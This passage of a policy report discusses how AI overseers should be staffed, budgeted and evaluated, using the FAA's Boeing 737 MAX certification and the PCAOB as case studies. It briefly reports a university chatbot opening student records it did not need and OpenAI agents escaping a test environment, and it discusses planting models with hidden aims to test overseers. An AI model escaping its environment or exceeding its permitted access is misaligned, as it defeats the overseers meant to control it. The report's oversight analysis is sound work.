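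A more awkward problem is that the best tools come from the companies being examined. McFadyen and her co-authors at UK AISI used a small OpenAI model to grade answers on two of their benchmarks, including answers from OpenAI's own models. The risk of bias is small for exam questions with known answers, but larger for judging whether a model's behaviour looks deceptive, because a grader from the same company may have learned the same blind spots in training.

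Using a lab's AI tools also creates confidentiality problems. An examiner who asks Claude to summarise OpenAI's internal records sends OpenAI's secrets to a competitor's servers. A lab that sees an overseer's requests can also work out what the overseer is looking for. Contracts can limit what the lab keeps, but the overseer has to trust the lab it is meant to check to honour them.

Open models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, solve most of this. AISI put them four to eight months behind the best closed models as of late 2025. An overseer could sensibly use an open model for confidential files and models from two competing labs for everything else, with a person checking where the two disagree. The overseer will need its own hardware for the confidential work, which makes the AI Office's lack of a clear plan more serious.

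### Who judges the output

People still have to check whether an agent's work is right. In OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematical manuscripts the day after it released them, and it revised 14 others. Those mistakes came to light quickly because mathematicians can recognise a faulty argument. An agent's plausible but mistaken account of why a model's training was safe could go uncorrected for years if nobody at the oversight body had the expertise to spot the error.

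This limits which posts AI can replace. Agents could take over much of the compliance auditors' first reading and much of the repetitive testing. They are much less useful for the three posts that need frontier training experience, because those people judge evidence that is hard to interpret. A unit that used AI heavily might therefore employ fewer people, with a larger share of them in jobs the labs also want to fill.

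### Dividing the money

The budget below is one reasonable starting point for the illustrative unit, assuming that it tests 20 models a year.

| Item | Basis | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Agents for technical staff | 27 people at $600 a day, OpenAI's August median | $3.6 million |
| Hacking tests | 71 tasks, 5 attempts each, $10 an attempt | $0.07 million |
| Very long tasks | 20 tasks, 5 attempts each, $1,000 an attempt | $2.0 million |
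| **Total** | | **$5.6 million** |

That is nearly as much as the unit would spend on salaries at $150,000 each, or on raising the 13 contested posts to lab-level pay. A unit that can afford either the computing power or the raises, but not both, should usually buy the computing power first. Even testers on lab salaries will miss what the model can do if they have to stop every attempt at 2.5 million tokens. The $3.6 million for agents is the least certain figure in the table, so the unit could start with half of it and add more if staff keep running into their limits.

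The three specialists who judge the hardest evidence are the exception. If the unit can't fill those posts at its normal salaries, it should fund them from the agent budget.

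## Judging whether an overseer is competent enough

An overseer with well-paid staff, legal powers and plenty of computing power can miss a dangerous model that a much cheaper overseer might catch. Governments and donors that fund an overseer therefore need evidence of what it finds. The tests below provide some, although an overseer could do well on any one of them and still be poor at its job.

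| Test | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does it find faults planted for it? | Share it finds of the faults an outside party has hidden in models, logs or reports | Planted faults may be easier than real ones, and small trials are imprecise |
| Can it reproduce a lab's results? | Share of a random sample of the lab's scores that it matches, within a margin set beforehand | Using the lab's code and settings also copies the lab's mistakes |
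| Has it contradicted a lab and turned out to be right? | A dated log of disagreements and how each ended | Private corrections leave no public trace, and many disputes stay open |
| How much of its evidence did the lab select? | For each main conclusion, the share of evidence that the overseer chose or produced itself | The one document that matters may still be missing |
| How long do key posts stay empty? | Days empty per critical post per year | Acting heads, hasty hires and abolished posts all improve the figure |
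| Where do its staff go next? | Destinations of everyone who left in the past three years | Labs may hire the toughest examiners rather than the most lenient |

### Planted faults

Suppose another country's institute slips ten faulty items into an overseer's routine work. One is a model with a hidden aim, another is a safety report that leaves out a bad result, and so on. The overseer finds seven. Its detection rate looks like 70 per cent, but the true rate, p, could be very different. To find the lowest plausible value of p, a statistician works out when a result as good as seven would become a 2.5 per cent fluke:

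P(7 or more found out of 10) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.35

A result of seven or fewer becomes equally unlikely when p reaches about 0.93. The 95 per cent interval for p therefore runs from about 35 to 93 per cent, so the overseer might miss nearly two in three faults or fewer than one in ten.

| Faults found | 95% interval for the true detection rate |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 35–93% |
| 21 of 30 | 51–85% |
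| 70 of 100 | 60–79% |

If a second overseer found only four of the ten, chance could explain its lower score. Two overseers that each really found about half of all faults would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. Ten faults are still enough to identify a very poor overseer, because one that finds none of them very probably has a true detection rate below 31 per cent.

Larger trials take a lot of staff time. If each planted model took a team two weeks to examine, 100 would take almost four years. Doctored logs and reports are much quicker to check, and an overseer could pool several years of small trials. But an examiner who is good at spotting a doctored log may be bad at finding a hidden aim, so the organisers should report results for each kind of fault separately, which makes the samples smaller.

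The organisers should also include items with no fault, because an overseer that called everything faulty would otherwise get full marks. Examiners shouldn't know which items are part of the trial, and they should get no more time than usual.

Two overseers can estimate their detection rates without planting vulnerabilities if they examine the same model separately. Suppose one finds 20 vulnerabilities, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The first overseer found ten of the second's 15, which suggests that it detects about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities and that the model has about 30 in all. If both overseers tend to find the same easy vulnerabilities, the estimated detection rate will be too high.

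### Matching a lab's results and disagreeing with them

An overseer that can reproduce a lab's scores has competent engineers and enough access, but it may be measuring the wrong thing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also houses CAISI, regularly tested commercial face-recognition systems for years. Raji and colleagues write that before 2019 it didn't measure differences between demographic groups, and so missed that systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Its overall accuracy scores could have been reproducible without revealing those differences. An audit by outside researchers had drawn attention to the problem.

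An overseer with technical staff may still lack independent evidence. The FDA's audit teams consist mostly of specialists, but according to Raji and colleagues, the agency largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks, which used limited, retrospective data, when it assessed medical devices that use AI.

An overseer's record of justified disagreement with a lab is harder to fake. METR's May 2026 review, which prompted Anthropic to plan changes, is a good example of such disagreement. The overseer should write down each disagreement before anyone knows how it will end, then record whether the lab changed its position, later evidence settled the dispute, or it stayed open.

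An overseer that never contradicts a lab may be missing errors. If one in ten of the lab's claims were wrong and the overseer caught 70 per cent of those, it would contradict about seven claims in every 100. The chance of checking 40 claims without contradicting any would then be about 5 per cent. The lab may be unusually careful, but the overseer's funders should find out why there was no disagreement. They should also ask whether the overseer raised objections privately, because outsiders won't see errors that the lab fixed before publication.

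### Who chose the evidence

METR's October 2026 review relied solely on Anthropic's risk report, so the lab had selected all the evidence about its models. An overseer can measure how much it depends on a lab's selection by sorting the evidence behind each main conclusion into four groups: what the lab volunteered, what the lab supplied on request, what the overseer produced itself, and what came from whistleblowers or other outsiders. Evidence supplied on request is better than volunteered evidence only if the overseer knew what to request.

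Even a good request can fail if the lab kept no records. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university's chatbot, which had started opening students' personal records that it didn't need. The engineers fixed the fault but didn't officially record it, because no internal rule required them to. If an auditor had asked the university for its list of incidents, even an honest answer would have left this one out. August also writes that OpenAI's internal teams saw warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company learned that its agents had escaped a test environment. An overseer could therefore measure how long it takes to hear of an incident after the lab's own staff first notice it.

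### Empty posts and departing staff

Vacancies are easy to count but matter only in posts the overseer can't do without. If a unit has three posts for people who can judge alignment evidence and one is empty for nine months, the unit has 75 per cent of its planned cover over a year, though the average for the whole office might hardly change. An acting head, as at CAISSI, fills the post on paper but may lack the authority or time to do the job.

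Departures are harder to interpret. Labs might hire lenient examiners as a reward, or they might prefer tough ones, like the lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). To tell which, the overseer can compare the findings of people who later joined a lab with those of colleagues who had similar cases and stayed. It is a warning sign if the leavers' findings became more lenient in their final year. With only a few departures a year, this comparison will be even less precise than a ten-fault trial, so the overseer should also look at individual cases. It should also track people who arrive from the labs, since they may judge their old colleagues too kindly.

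### The aviation regulator and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approved Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a single faulty sensor sent false readings to new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is a long inquiry into how this happened. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and are very critical of Boeing and the FAA. But they drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews, and much of their evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test documents.

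The FAA had long let people in the industry do some of its certification work. In 2005 it restructured the system and gave manufacturers more authority. Under the new system, Boeing employees called authorised representatives checked on the FAA's behalf that designs met its rules. These employees had excellent knowledge, but they worked for the company they were checking.

The system failed partly because information did not reach the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about this evidence, which Boeing had no legal duty to share, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.

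In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan. Three years later, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

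FAA staff with more expertise might have asked Boeing for more information. The House committee found that the FAA asked Boeing too few questions and did not examine its answers closely enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently judge how Boeing proposed to certify it. The panel also recommended a review of whether the FAA office that supervised Boeing had enough experienced engineers.

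An earlier case is better evidence that the FAA lacked enough expertise. After a battery fire on a Boeing 787 in 2013, accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the most severe effects of such a fire. The FAA had reviewed the assessment and did not notice the omission.

But on another 787 matter, protection against lightning, the FAA's own specialists found problems and managers overruled them, siding with Boeing. In a draft survey from 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the FAA's certification service believed that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the company's representatives who answered reported "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. These are opinions from people who chose to reply, but they are consistent with the documents.

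The FAA also didn't use all its powers. In 2015 Boeing settled a series of enforcement cases by paying $12 million and promising improvements. It would owe up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The $12 million equaled about five hours of Boeing's gross profit in 2018. By June 2019, according to a Washington Post report that the committee cites, Boeing had missed some of its obligations and the FAA had not demanded any of the extra money.

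Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but requires the FAA to approve each employee whom a manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf. Manufacturers must not interfere with those employees' work and must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. The Act also authorised money for the FAA to recruit and keep engineers and other specialists.

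Political support for the reform partly faded. After a two-year deadline, the Act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system, which the MAX lacks. In December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for the two versions of the MAX still awaiting approval, in exchange for other safety improvements.

### The audit regulator with unusually high pay

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit American public companies. The law calls for staff pay comparable to the private sector's. *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025) reports that the chair earned $672,676 a year from 2009 to 2025, and the other four board members $546,891 each.

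Ordinary staff are expensive too. The 2026 budget sets aside $272.9 million for personnel, and the board expected its headcount to fall from 864 to 817 over the year. That is about $325,000 per person, including benefits. The top of UK AISI's advertised range is about $225,000 for salary and pension. Few AI overseers could hope to match the PCAOB's inspection staff. In a PCAOB statement on the budget, Kara Stein, then a board member, said the organisation had over 500 experienced inspectors, who commonly reviewed more than 900 audits a year.

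The best-known measure of inspectors' findings is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The figures below are for the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) gives the figures for 2020 to 2024, and Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) gives the latest one.

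| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Inspectors choose most of the audits they review based on risk, so these figures don't describe audits in general. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that a deficiency doesn't always mean a company's accounts are wrong.

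The fall to 8 per cent could mean that audits improved or that the regulator got worse at reporting bad ones. If q is the share of inspected audits that are deficient and d is the share of those that end up in a published report, then

reported rate = q × d

Suppose inspectors detected 80 per cent of deficient audits in 2024 (d). The reported 20 per cent then implies that 25 per cent of the inspected audits were deficient (q). The 2025 figure of 8 per cent could mean that q fell to 10 per cent while d stayed the same, but it could equally mean that q stayed at 25 per cent while d fell to 32 per cent. Because both cases produce the same published rate, an overseer can't prove its competence, or a lab's improvement, by counting findings. It needs an independent estimate of d, which for audits a second team could get by re-inspecting a random sample.

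George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that better audits explain the whole change. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that random variation would produce such a fall about once in 14,000 times, so something must have changed. Extending the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. He also points out that the dates of the four final reports were spread over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. He suspects that some firms persuaded the board, or possibly the SEC, to remove findings that inspectors had proposed.

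Kramer admits this is speculation, and there is reason to think at least part of the improvement was real. The board's acting chair described better preliminary results in 2025, before the new chair arrived in February 2026. EY, whose rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, also improved, though less sharply, and about a third of their inspected audits were still deficient. It is unclear how much of the fall came from better audits.

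### Cuts to the board's pay and independence

Company fees fund the PCAOB, but this has not protected it from politics. The SEC appoints the board and, according to its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), must approve both the budget and the fee. The PCAOB survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). The SEC then removed four of the board's five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

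For 2026, the PCAOB chair's pay fell by 52 per cent, to about $323,000, and the other members' by 42 per cent, to about $317,000. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said in a statement that this brought pay closer to "the ethos of public service" (CFO Dive, 2026). The PCAOB's total budget fell from $399.7 million to $362.1 million. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports another cut, which still needs the SEC's approval.

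The budget cut may do little damage. An outgoing board member pointed out that the budget had grown by about 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025, and that the board had underspent its budget by an average of over 7 per cent a year since 2018. Most staff kept their salaries, although the best-paid did not. Stein was more worried about keeping talented people and attracting good leaders, and thought the effects might not be clear for several years. *PCAOB chief auditor Barbara Vanich to depart* (Hagy, 2026) reports that the chief auditor left in July 2026 after 17 years, but one departure doesn't show that the cuts are driving people out.

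Enforcement weakened before the new salaries took effect. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and penalties halved to around $17.6 million. The board finalised most of the year's cases before its chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July. The change in leadership is therefore a much more plausible cause than lower pay.

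High pay didn't prevent conflicts of interest either. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, partly because its staff had used confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of that information came from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired. The PCAOB's new chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY. Kramer says they should confirm that they stayed out of any decision about EY's results.

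### What higher pay could have changed

Higher salaries could have helped the FAA attract the experienced engineers that the international panel thought it might lack. Those engineers might have found the gap in the battery assessment or asked for Boeing's simulator results. But they would still have depended on Boeing to answer honestly, and managers could have overruled them. For the MCAS failure, a duty to disclose the ten-second result would have been cheaper than a general pay rise and probably more effective.

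The PCAOB's pay may well have helped it build a large, experienced staff, though there is no low-paid version to compare it with. Pay can't explain why the deficiency rate rose and fell, because board salaries didn't change between 2020 and 2025. The cuts came too late to make inspectors worse at finding deficiencies in the 2025 inspections, but new leaders had time to influence the final reports.

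Access to Chinese auditors is a clearer example of something higher pay couldn't secure. For years the PCAOB couldn't inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, although its board was already earning the higher salaries. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove companies from American stock exchanges if the PCAOB couldn't inspect their auditors. China reached an agreement with the board in August 2022, and by the end of 2025 it had inspected all the mainland and Hong Kong firms that audited US-listed companies.

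Anyone judging an AI overseer should therefore look at how findings change between an examiner's first draft and publication. Kramer suggests that companies ask their auditors which findings disappeared from the draft inspection reports, and why. An AI overseer could publish how many findings it dropped or softened after a lab objected, and how often managers overruled its specialists, without revealing any of the lab's secrets. Some changes will be justified, because labs sometimes correct real mistakes. An independent reviewer with access to the drafts could check a sample and judge whether the examiners changed their conclusions because of evidence or pressure.
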